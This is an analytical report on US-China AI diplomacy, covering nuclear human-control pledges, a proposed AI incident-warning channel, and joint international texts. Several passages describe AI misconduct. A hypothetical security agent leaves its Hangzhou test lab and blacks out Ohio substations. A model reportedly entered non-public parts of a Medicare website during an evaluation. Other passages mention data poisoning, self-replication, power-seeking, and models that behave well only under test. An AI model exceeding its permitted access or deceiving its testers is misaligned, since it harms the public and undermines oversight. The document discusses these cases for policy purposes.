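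China's own policy papers support the general principle of human control. In the white paper that China's Foreign Ministry posted that November, Beijing wrote that humans must take ultimate responsibility and that "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control. Li Chijiang, a senior Chinese arms-control official, used nearly the same wording at an international summit on military AI, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. The white paper's section on military AI mentions neither the Lima statement nor the decision to use nuclear weapons, but a nuclear missile is presumably a relevant weapons system, so the Lima promise fits within Chinese policy.

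The presidents did not repeat the promise when they discussed AI again. Each government published three sentences on AI in September 2026, and none of them were about weapons.

### Bessent's account of Shenzhen

In November 2026, the day after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had reached an understanding on AI in military decisions generally. Such an understanding would go well beyond Lima. He counted it among the main achievements of the trip and said that competition over AI would not affect it.

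His wording shifted in the quotations AsiaOne published. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then, in the same sentence, that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later he spoke of humans being involved before either side launches a "major military operation". The first version covers every military use of AI, while the other two cover only major operations.

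It is hard to believe that either country intends to keep the broad version of the promise. When CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, examined the issue, nuclear command in both countries still required a human decision, but the shipboard defence systems that might be used in a naval confrontation did not. These systems are useful because a sailor may be too slow to stop an incoming missile. If their software counts as AI, the broad promise would require both navies to change how they defend their ships, and neither government has announced such a change.

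Bessent therefore probably meant the narrower promise, which depends on the word "major", a term nobody has defined. If a general approves an air campaign and software then picks 4,000 targets over the following month, the promise has been kept because a human launched the operation. The promise would also allow an armed drone to sink a coastguard boat near a disputed reef without human approval, since sinking one boat isn't a major military action, even though it could lead to one the same day. Chinese policy has a similar loophole in its phrase "relevant weapons systems", since Beijing decides which systems are relevant.

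As of early December, there is no public sign that Beijing has confirmed the military wording. Xinhua's account of the meeting includes Xi's call for human control of AI, but it mentions neither armed forces nor military operations. There are two possible explanations. Xi and Trump may have discussed military decisions in terms close to Bessent's, and Chinese officials may have left that part out, as they did at first with the incident alerts in September. Or Trump may have agreed with Xi's general remark, and Bessent may have made it more precise on television.

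However, the September omission lasted only five days, and more than two weeks have passed since Shenzhen. Chinese officials have also shown that they will publish a sentence about weapons when they have agreed on one, as they did in Lima. After the May summit, the White House reported agreements on Iran and North Korea that Chinese statements did not confirm, so another one-sided account would not be surprising.

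China may still accept what Bessent described, since its published position on human control is close enough that Xi could have agreed without changing any policy. But to learn what their president had promised, generals in either country would have to rely on a television interview given by a finance official. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted at the end of November in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

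### What "human control" leaves open

The Lima sentence is better documented than the Shenzhen understanding, but the two governments have never published a shared definition of human control.

Since 2019, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run an unofficial (Track 2) expert dialogue on AI in national security. The participants decided that each team should write its own glossary to show the other what it meant by its terms, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*. No common glossary had followed by October 2025, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025). The Chinese experts had begun to explain what they meant by "meaningful human control", a phrase missing from the American list. Such work is slow but not hopeless, since China has led the five recognised nuclear powers,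 including the United States, in compiling two editions of a glossary of nuclear terms, according to China's Foreign Ministry.

The most important gap in the Lima promise is that it covers the decision but not the advice behind it. In Lima, the United States and China promised human control over "the decision". With Britain and France, the United States has also promised human control over actions critical to "informing and executing" the decision. Informing includes early warning, when satellites and radars detect a possible attack and somebody has to judge whether it is real. A country could let software make that judgment entirely and give its president the result without breaking the Lima promise, but this would be hard to reconcile with the wording agreed with Britain and France. Even that wording leaves room for interpretation, because someone has to decide which actions are "critical".

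RSIS lists several ways that machine advice can be wrong without being easy to notice. There is little real data on nuclear attacks to train a model on, so a system that does well in simulations may fail in use. An enemy might corrupt the training data to make the system ignore a particular threat, and the tampering might go unnoticed until a crisis. People under pressure may also rely too heavily on a model's recommendation because it seems more objective than a colleague's opinion. This last problem, known as automation bias, undermines the promise most directly, because officers who always accept the machine's answer still have formal control but no longer act as a check.

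Speed makes this worse. Chinese scholars have written about a battlefield "singularity" and Americans about "hyperwar", both meaning a point at which combat moves too fast for people to follow (CNAS, 2021). A commander who insists on approving each shot may lose to one who doesn't. The temptation to drop human approval is weaker for nuclear weapons than for ships and drones, which may be why the nuclear promise was easier to make.

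### A warning with six minutes to spare

In a hypothetical case, an officer is on night duty at a US or Chinese missile-warning centre when a satellite detects three bursts of heat in the ocean. Within seconds, software classifies them as missile launches and displays a confidence of 99%. If the missiles are real, the officer has six minutes to tell the country's leaders, who will need the remaining time to respond.

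She spends the first minute reading the alert and confirming that the satellite is working. In the second minute, she calls a radar station, where the operator tells her that missiles on that path would stay below the horizon for another three minutes. Meanwhile, a second program also rates an attack as likely, but it uses the same satellite data and would repeat any mistake in them, so it doesn't independently confirm the alert. In the fifth minute, the radar operator reports a faint track that might be a missile or clutter. She has a minute left, and the number 99 is still on the screen. She could report a probable attack or say that she doesn't know.

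That number is less informative than it looks. Suppose that in quiet times a real attack comes on one day in 100,000, and that the system practically never misses one. Suppose it also raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. Over 100,000 quiet days, it would give one true alarm and ten false ones. Any particular alarm would have a 1 in 11 chance of being real, or about 9%, even though the system is extremely accurate by ordinary standards.

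Now suppose the alarm comes during a crisis over Taiwan, when the chance of an attack has risen to one in 1,000 each day. Over 100,000 such days, the system would produce 100 true alarms and still only ten false ones, so an alarm would be real about 91% of the time. The screen would look the same in both cases, so to interpret it the officer needs to know how likely war is that night, which the satellite can't measure. The 91% figure also holds only if the false-alarm rate hasn't gone up, and it might have, because a crisis fills the sea and sky with unusual activity that the software may never have encountered in training.

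CNAS notes that human judgement narrowly averted disaster in some of the most dangerous false warnings of the Cold War. An officer who receives a false warning today can avert disaster only if she has other evidence, time to consider it and no fear of punishment for doubting the warning system. The Lima statement requires none of these. If she reports the false warning as a probable attack and her president orders a launch, both countries will still have kept their word, because a human made the decision.

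China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first doesn't remove the danger. If Chinese leaders waited for a warhead to land before responding, they would have far more than six minutes, and they would know an alarm was false when nothing landed. But a government that launched on a false warning of an incoming attack would be striking first while believing it was retaliating.

### The five tests

| Test | Lima: the decision to use nuclear weapons | Shenzhen: "major military actions" |
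|---|---|---|
| Both publish the same words | Yes | No, only Bessent's account |
| Survives a change of leader or a crisis | Partly | Too early to judge |
| A body meets again to carry it out | No | No sign of one |
| Enters law or doctrine | American policy came first; no published Chinese doctrine cites Lima | No sign |
| Each side can check | No | No |

The second test is the hardest to apply to Lima. Neither country has withdrawn the promise, and under Trump the United States has restated a stronger version of the principle. China still has the same leader, and its general policy is still in line with the promise. The promise has therefore lasted better than the Geneva dialogue did. But each country has maintained its own principle separately, and Lima was new because the two stated it together. They have also had no nuclear crisis since, so nobody knows how the promise would hold up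 in one.

To pass the fourth test, the Lima statement has to change something. The United States' written policy on human control doesn't count, because it is two years older than the statement and would presumably exist if Biden had never gone to Peru. A change is most likely to come from China, which had no joint pledge with Washington before 2024. But China has not published a doctrine applying the Lima pledge to its nuclear forces, and it abstained on the UN resolution that urged nuclear powers to publish such a doctrine if they hadn't already.

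## What would a warning channel for AI incidents do?

Under the incident channel that Trump and Xi endorsed in September 2026, the country whose AI system had gone wrong would tell the other, ideally before anyone drew the wrong conclusion. This would help an official who is watching the other country's software misbehave and doesn't know why. A promise to keep humans in charge of weapons is little help in that situation.

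Bessent called his proposal a "notification mechanism" when he described it to reporters on 20 September, the Associated Press reported in *Bessent* (2026). He also said he wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency".

Bessent's description had changed by 10 November. In September he had defined an incident by its potential to threaten national security. According to Newsroom America's summary of his November speech, a direct channel would let either nation promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models, so the definition now depended partly on whose model was involved.

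The later version gives each government a clearer job, because it would report only on its own country's systems rather than on everything it notices. But it fits poorly with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and which include many of China's best. If a gang in Europe used a Chinese model to break into an American bank, Beijing would be expected to report the incident but might be the last to hear of it. Bessent has complained about attacks that use Chinese models, so this problem would probably come up early.

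He also spoke in November of establishing the channel, which suggests it didn't exist yet. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the channel is operating.

### What nobody has announced

Two days before the Shenzhen summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the public statements still did not define an incident or specify who would staff the channel and what either side should do after an alert. They also set no deadline, apart from Bessent's remark about promptness.

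The most detailed Chinese agenda comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. Foreign analysts read the account for hints of official thinking, though it can't commit the government to anything. Soon after the September summit, it reported in *What Will China and the US Discuss in November's AI Dialogue?* that someone close to the Chinese negotiators had blamed the lack of detail on a shortage of time. The two countries planned to take up specifics in November.

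The account then suggested that the two sides first agree on levels of risk, including which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. It said they should next settle the rules for notification, and finally place AI within their wider exchanges and let more countries be heard.

Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, had worked out a fuller design after the May summit. Their paper, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, proposed a small, voluntary channel between civilian agencies. The three versions compare as follows.

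| | Bessent | Yuyuan Tantian | Elmgren and Koh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which incidents? | Serious ones involving either country's models | Loss of control and escape, graded on a shared scale | Sudden events that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response |
| How fast? | Promptly | Within a set time, not yet named | Faster than existing hotlines allow |
| Who runs it? | Not stated | Not stated | Diplomats, backed by each country's AI specialists |
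| What if a country stays silent? | Not stated | Some form of constraint | No penalty, because notification is voluntary |

The disagreement is sharpest in the last row, where the Chinese account is more demanding. It argued that the mechanism must not remain a verbal promise and that the two sides need rules for dealing with a failure to notify. The American designs avoid such requirements. A voluntary channel is certainly easier to agree on, but the other side can't infer anything from silence. If notification were required within six hours, silence in the seventh would at least mean that someone had broken the rule or didn't know what was happening. But penalties would give an official who missed the deadline a reason to pretend that he never knew about the incident.

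Deciding which incidents are serious is also hard. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the think tank Center for American Progress wanted the September dialogue to establish a way to define urgent safety concerns. An incident from June 2026 shows how hard it can be to classify a case. During an internal OpenAI training and evaluation exercise, a model entered non-public parts of a website that reports statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but EconoTimes reported that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to individual patients' records.

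That event would not qualify under Elmgren and Koh's definition, because it endangered neither life nor property. But if the website had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Beijing would surely have wanted to know, and would have been angry to learn of it from a company's blog months later. A low threshold for reporting would produce many messages of little interest, while a high one would leave out early signs that a kind of AI system tends to access places it shouldn't.

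Who staffs the channel matters because the first people to know about an incident will usually work for a company. Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American side with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already has testing agreements with the main American laboratories. They suggest the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, China's main AI regulator, for the Chinese side. They admit that neither country has a mature system for getting companies to report incidents to their own government. American officials seem to have noticed this gap, since Stanciuc cites a report that they planned to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats.

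None of these agencies led the negotiations, and the planned memorandum on military crisis communication would give the armed forces their own arrangement. If a civilian AI agent damaged something of military importance, the warning might therefore belong on either line, and an official would have to choose while the damage continued.

### An agent in the power grid

Suppose a Chinese security company builds an AI agent to look for flaws in the controllers that open and close circuit breakers. The agent is supposed to practise on a rack of controllers in a Hangzhou laboratory. After testing them all, it finds controllers of the same type connected to the internet in Ohio and continues its tests there. It opens breakers at eleven substations, cutting power to some 400,000 people in freezing weather, though nobody in China ordered an attack.

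Within half an hour, engineers at the Ohio utility see that the commands came from outside. An hour after that, federal investigators trace them to servers that a Chinese company rents. American agencies have accused Chinese state hackers of hiding in US infrastructure for years, so the investigators already have a plausible explanation. The White House asks for options for responding, and one of them is a cyberattack on the Chinese grid.

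An engineer in Hangzhou notices unfamiliar addresses in the agent's logs forty minutes after the first breaker opens. She shuts the agent down and calls her manager, who takes two hours to make sure before telling the government that the company has blacked out part of America. The regulator takes another hour to understand the problem, and the foreign ministry takes an hour to approve a message. The warning reaches Washington four hours and forty minutes after the outage began. If the president decided to retaliate in the fourth hour, the channel would have failed even though nobody was especially slow. A duty desk that could send a first notice without asking permission might have warned Washington within an hour, before the investigators had traced the servers.

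A timely warning could give the president a reason to wait. Tianjiao Jiang, a scholar at Fudan University, has proposed a military hotline on which a government could explain that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Jiang is particularly worried that one country's automated defences will respond to suspicious activity and the other country will mistake the response for an attack. In this case, American defensive software might already be probing the Hangzhou servers by the second hour.

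The warning could also help engineers restore the power. If the message listed every controller the agent had touched and described the flaw it exploited, utilities in other states could disconnect the same type of equipment. This benefit depends much less on trust, because an engineer in Ohio can check in minutes whether the description is correct.

But the helpful details are the ones Chinese officials would least like to send. They would reveal that a Chinese agent can break into this controller and how, which China's intelligence services might have preferred to keep secret, and that the regulator hadn't known what the company was running. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested to EconoTimes that cooperation might begin with technical information that isn't sensitive. That is a sensible start, but it would encourage messages such as "we are aware of an anomaly and are looking into it", which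 would not help anyone in Ohio.

American officials would have good reasons to doubt even a detailed warning. A government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident, and Washington could not inspect the laboratory. Technical details would make the warning somewhat more credible, because a state that wanted to prolong the blackout would hesitate to explain how to restore power. But it might reveal one way into the grid to protect others. A warning would be more persuasive if it arrived before investigators had found the servers, while Beijing could still hope to hide the source of the attack.

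Elmgren and Koh would keep arguments about blame off the channel and handle clearly hostile acts by a state elsewhere. Their rule would probably help the channel survive, since such conversations usually end because of accusations. But it is less useful in the first few hours, because US officials wouldn't yet know whether the act was hostile and would want to ask about that most.

### The line between Washington and Moscow

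During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, some of the most urgent messages between the American and Soviet leaders took hours to arrive. The two governments agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct link and opened it that August. The link was a pair of teleprinters, not the red telephone shown in films. Written messages gave the translators time to work and reduced the risk of mishearing a word. Operators at both ends tested the line every hour.

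The leaders first used the hotline in a crisis on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, later recalled that an officer telephoned him that morning to say the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wanted to talk to the president. The officer had called McNamara, by his account, because the line ended in the Pentagon and nobody had extended it to the White House. The link was nearly four years old by then, and operators had tested it tens of thousands of times.

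Three days later, Washington used the line to try to prevent a misunderstanding, as governments might use the AI channel. Israeli forces had attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, off the Egyptian coast, and an American aircraft carrier sent planes towards it. Moscow, which was backing Egypt, might have concluded that the United States was joining the war. President Lyndon Johnson told Kosygin that the planes were going only to investigate, and Kosygin passed the message to Egypt.

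The line carried threats as well. On 10 June Kosygin warned that the Soviet Union might act militarily if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria, and Johnson moved American warships closer to the Syrian coast. So the two leaders didn't have to trust each other for the line to be useful, but they did need to know quickly what the other was saying. They also had other ways to check it. Soviet ships were following the American fleet and could see roughly where its aircraft went. A warning about an AI agent in a Hangzhou laboratory would be harder to check, because American ships can't observe what the agent is doing.

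Washington and Moscow understood what their link was for. Christopher LaRoche points to their crisis contacts as an example in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes. But he argues that the United States and China still have no shared criteria for when an AI incident warrants notice, and no common understanding of how to respond.

### Calls that Beijing did not take

China and the United States already have crisis lines, and their record is poor. Elmgren and Koh write that calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again in April 2001, when an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on the island, where China held its 24 crew members for eleven days.

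The two militaries later added a Defense Telephone Link, but calls require 48 hours' notice, so in the Ohio case the conversation would have begun two days after the blackout began. China did not use the link during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, or in February 2023 after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country. China's defence ministry said it refused to talk in 2023 because Washington had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue. By that reasoning, a call is a reward for good behaviour, whereas American officials think calls are most necessary when relations are at their worst.

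Part of the explanation is how the Chinese government works. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, whom AsiaOne quotes, writes that no Chinese official wants to communicate with the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". A duty officer who answers the phone before then might contradict the eventual position, and would get no credit for taking the initiative.

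Refusing to answer is also an easy way for China to show displeasure, and it can resume contact later in exchange for something. Elmgren and Koh expect Americans to worry about this, because China has sought concessions before for taking part in joint mechanisms. Chinese strategists also have the more substantial objection that a reliable crisis line would make it safer, and so easier, for American ships and aircraft to keep patrolling close to China's coast. From Beijing's point of view, some risk of an accident may help keep the Americans away.

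That last argument doesn't apply very well to AI. If a Chinese company's agent escapes, the danger comes from China's own industry, not from an American patrol, and keeping the risk high would deter nobody. The problem of hierarchy does apply, and it probably matters more for sending warnings than for receiving them. A Chinese officer can read an American notice without replying, but to send one, his superiors would have to admit a mistake to a rival, and each would have a reason to wait for someone more senior to decide.

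The balloon affair suggests how a warning might work. Beijing said the balloon was a civilian weather research craft that the wind had blown off course. If so, China had an object out of control over American territory for several days, which is close to the situation the AI channel is for. Beijing gave its explanation publicly on 3 February, after Washington had revealed the balloon, and American officials did not believe it. A private notice a week earlier might not have convinced them either, but it would have been harder to dismiss.

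### What specialists think it needs

*Before the first AI crisis*, a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, argues that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before they face an emergency (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). Steve Kelly, a former White House cybersecurity official, took part in unofficial meetings in China before the May summit. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly and Beall describe that work, which included testing frameworks and building relationships, as the foundation serious dialogue requires.

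The hourly tests on the Moscow line support their case, though McNamara's phone call shows that operators can practise for years without their superiors learning anything. China's behaviour in 2022 is a bigger problem, because the two militaries were in the habit of talking and China still broke off talks after Pelosi's visit. To avoid this, Elmgren and Koh would put the channel in civilian agencies, since governments tend to suspend military contacts first. Jiang wants a military line. That makes sense for incidents involving weapons, but for an accident like the one in Ohio, a civilian channel looks more likely to be open when someone needs it.

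Erica Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, applies a less demanding standard to the channel, treating it as a confidence-building measure without enforcement or verification. She would judge it by whether it makes the two rivals more transparent to each other and helps them communicate well enough to lower the risk of accidental escalation. This seems the fairer standard. But the channel would then depend on both governments continuing to want it, since neither can compel the other to use it.

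Lonergan adds that China sees AI as a danger to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. This could make it harder to agree on the shared grades of risk that Yuyuan Tantian proposed. Chinese officials might consider it a serious incident if an American chatbot spread political material banned in China, but few American officials would agree.

A standing group of officials could work through such disagreements before a crisis. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose one modelled on the talks in which the two militaries discuss encounters at sea. It would agree on definitions, exchange routine information, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. The reviews would show each side whether the other's warning had been accurate, and so how far to believe the next one. Godek and Elmgren conclude from earlier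 US-China dialogues that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides benefit.

The first two conditions look doubtful. The November exchange seems to have been part of a summit, and Yuyuan Tantian's wish to bring in more countries would widen the scope and conflict with Kratsios's objection to global governance. The third looks better. Elmgren and Koh argue that Beijing will have little reason to demand concessions in return for the channel if both governments have similar worries, and they see signs that they do. Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos model appears to have prompted closer US government oversight of advanced AI. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Xi called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI in a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, according to CISS,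 a research centre at Tsinghua University.

Even a channel that met every condition would help only after something had gone wrong. Gilad Abiri makes this point in Caixin's *What Should the China-US AI Dialogue Discuss Next?* (2026). He calls the agreement a good first step, but wants the two governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. In the Ohio case, the company could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting its laboratory from the internet.

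## Where else have Americans and Chinese backed the same words on AI?

At the first global summit on AI safety, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the American and Chinese governments both endorsed the idea that companies building the most powerful AI systems should test them for safety. Officials from both countries have since had to decide whether to back common texts at other summits and at the United Nations. Scientists and former officials from the two countries have agreed on much more specific wording than either government has signed.

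### Bletchley Park

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through deliberate misuse or by not doing what people intended. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. American and Chinese officials have since discussed these dangers with each other, along with accidental war, which the declaration doesn't mention.

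Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, shared the stage with Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, two weeks after her department tightened its restrictions on selling AI chips to China. The joint appearance showed that the two governments would discuss the dangers of AI in public while they were in conflict over chips. That was news at the time, because they had no official dialogue on AI and Biden's meeting with Xi at Woodside was still two weeks away.

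The United States and China gave up nothing to attend the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, so neither could learn much from it about what the other would give up. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, took more of a political risk by inviting China despite objections from members of his own party, including his predecessor, Liz Truss.

The declaration requires very little. The signatories resolved to cooperate, to support research, and to act "as appropriate", and they accepted that each country's approach might differ with its laws and circumstances. If an American company had discovered in 2024 that its model could guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, the US government could have told China, only Britain, or nobody without breaking its commitments. The only promise with a date was to meet again in 2024, which the governments did in Seoul that May.

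On the summit's first day, the United States and China endorsed the same sentence about testing. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, which included the United States but not China, agreed with leading AI companies that governments should help test new models before release.

### Eleven texts and votes

The table gives each government's position on the main international texts about AI since 2023. None of these texts commits a government to a specific limit on AI.

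| Date | Text or vote | Led or hosted by | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Call to Action, first military AI conference, The Hague | Netherlands, South Korea | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Britain | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| November 2023 | Political declaration on military AI | United States | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| March 2024 | UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI | United States | Sponsored | Co-sponsored |
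| May 2024 | Seoul AI summit declaration and ministerial statement | South Korea, Britain | Signed | Did not sign |
| July 2024 | UN resolution on helping poorer countries use AI | China | Co-sponsored | Sponsored |
| September 2024 | Blueprint for Action, second military AI conference, Seoul | South Korea, Netherlands | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| February 2025 | Paris AI summit statement | France, India | Did not sign | Signed |
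| February 2026 | Pathways to Action, third military AI conference, A Coruña | Spain | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| February 2026 | Vote on the members of the UN scientific panel on AI | United Nations | Voted against | Supported the panel |
| February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | India | Endorsed | Endorsed |

The United States backed more of these texts than China did until 2025, when the pattern reversed. The Biden administration backed all seven texts that came up during its term, and China backed four of them. Since Trump's return, China has backed three out of four and the United States only one.

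Before 2025, Beijing tended to support texts that came from the United Nations and to stay out of those that Washington or its allies had drafted. Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador, called the UN "the most representative and most inclusive international forum" for governing AI. The Hague and Bletchley are exceptions to this pattern, but the Seoul summit fits it. Ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' declaration there, and 27 countries and the European Union signed the ministers' statement, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China attended the ministers' session but signed neither document.

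### The two UN resolutions of 2024

The two governments came closest to cooperating on a text at the UN General Assembly in 2024, when each co-sponsored the other's resolution. *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (Mishra, 2024) reports that the Assembly adopted the American resolution in March without a vote. That resolution called on countries to monitor AI for risks and to protect personal data and human rights. China was among its 123 co-sponsors. The Assembly adopted the Chinese resolution on 1 July, also by consensus. This one urged rich countries to share knowledge and technology so that poorer ones could benefit from AI. According to Razdan, more than 140 countries sponsored it, including the United States.

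Fu told reporters that the resolutions complemented each other and thanked Washington for its help. At the same appearance, he attacked a rule that the US Treasury had proposed ten days earlier to restrict American investment in Chinese AI and chips. He argued that the rule did not foster the "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" that China's resolution called for (Lederer, 2024, *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*).

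The two governments had sponsored the same sentence but disagreed about its meaning on the day it passed. The US evidently thought the phrase did not limit its investment policy, or it would not have sponsored the resolution. Bloomberg (2024) called the resolution largely symbolic, which is fair as a description of its legal effect, but it was useful to China, which could quote the phrase against US investment policy from then on.

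Both resolutions dealt only with civilian AI. Governments discussed weapons elsewhere, and the two rivals found it harder to agree there.

### How both left the military conferences

In 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea began a series of conferences on the responsible use of military AI. The United States and China both endorsed the Call to Action from the first conference, in The Hague. The State Department also presented its own declaration there, which dozens of countries later joined but China did not.

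The early draft of the American declaration included a sentence calling on governments to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The State Department removed that sentence before it opened the declaration for endorsement in November 2023. Nearly the same words appeared in the Blueprint for Action at the second conference, in Seoul in September 2024, which the United States endorsed and China refused to endorse.

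Two months later in Lima, Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The timing suggests that Beijing had less trouble with that principle than with the earlier, broader wording, which also covers early warning and command systems, or with accepting the principle at a conference run by American allies. This is an inference, because Chinese officials haven't said which it was.

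Neither government endorsed the declaration from the third conference, held in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026. It was the first time that both had declined, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). Delegations from 85 countries attended, but only 35 countries endorsed the declaration at first. Geopolitechs takes the figure of 35 from a Chinese newspaper. The list in the Spanish foreign ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45.

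The Spanish text wasn't demanding. It omitted the legally binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons that an expert commission attached to the conferences had recommended. The American refusal probably had more to do with politics than with any particular clause. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reported that several delegates blamed tension between Washington and its European allies for a general reluctance to sign. RSIS mentions concern that the United States might annex Greenland. The United States had also voted against a UN resolution on military AI a few months earlier, which suggests that Washington had turned against this kind of text in general.

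Worse relations among the Western allies don't explain why China stayed out, because it had also stayed out in Seoul, when those relations were much better. Its delegate in A Coruña still spoke of strengthening exchanges and cooperation with all countries.

### Trump's objection to global rules

The American change of direction began in Paris in February 2025, when Vice-President JD Vance tried to move the discussion "from safety to opportunity", as the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, put it a year later (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). China signed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain declined to.

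Kratsios told the next summit, in New Delhi, that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Yet the United States signed the New Delhi Declaration that same week, which Brookings found noteworthy because it had refused to sign in Paris. According to Fortune (2026), 88 countries and international organisations adopted the declaration. It was easy to accept because it created no body with authority over anyone and, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), contained no concrete commitments.

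The only text in the table that both governments have backed since Trump's return came from the New Delhi summit. Hardly any Chinese people attended, because the summit coincided with the Chinese New Year, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026).

The administration rejects two United Nations bodies on AI, as a vote earlier that month shows. The General Assembly created them, a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on governing it, in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. When the Assembly met to appoint the panel's 40 members, the American delegate demanded a recorded vote and called the two bodies a "significant overreach". The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States, according to the United Nations' *General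 Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. China's delegate asked the panel to make help for developing countries a core issue.

The panel can't regulate anything. Its members serve in a personal capacity and write an annual summary of existing research. The United States seems to have objected to what such a body might lead to, since the US delegate warned against attempts to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The first Global Dialogue went ahead in Geneva in July 2026 with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). Brookings (2026) saw a widening American-Chinese divide in that summer's meetings.

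Trump made the objection himself on 19 November, when he addressed Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on the day he met Xi, but reporters disagree about one important word. According to Castillo and Kurtenbach (2026), in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, he vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI. In the White House press pool's version, which appears in IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), he opposed "any form of robust regulation". Somebody may have misheard, since "globalist" and "robust" could sound similar in a large hall.

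A president who opposes "globalist" rules could still sign a strict law at home or make a deal with China alone, while one who opposes all robust regulation could do neither. The "globalist" version fits better with what Kratsios and the UN delegation had been saying all year, and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reads the speech that way. In the pool's account, Trump also called AI "almost completely good" and said that its bad elements needed careful management.

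Xi had called for shared rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai in July. So for now, an arrangement both presidents can accept has to be small and probably has to exclude other countries. The incident channel is small and limited to the two countries.

### The scientists' red lines

Scientists can publish joint statements without their governments' approval, and some have used that freedom to be precise. In October 2023, about two weeks before the Bletchley summit, a small group of Western and Chinese researchers met at Ditchley Park, an English country house, for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The conveners included Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University.

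At their second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on five red lines. They wanted no AI system to be able to do the following:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm
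- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross one of the other lines

The last line protects the other four because engineers find out what a model can do mainly by testing it. A model that behaved well only during tests could pass them while being able to do everything else on the list.

These lines are much clearer than anything in the two governments' texts. An agent that copied itself onto rented servers without permission would cross the first line, and nobody would need to decide whether the event was "serious". The other lines depend more on judgement. For example, a chemistry textbook helps a weapon designer a little, so regulators would have to decide how much help counts as substantial. The group returned to enforcement in Venice that September, calling for research on verification and for governments to prepare together for AI emergencies.

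The Ditchley meeting probably wasn't the source of the Bletchley text, though some of the same dangers appear in both. Diplomats usually start drafting a declaration for 28 countries more than two weeks before a summit, and British officials had been discussing misuse and loss of control for months. The five Beijing red lines are a better test of whether such meetings influence official texts, because they are so specific. No text that both governments have signed includes any of them.

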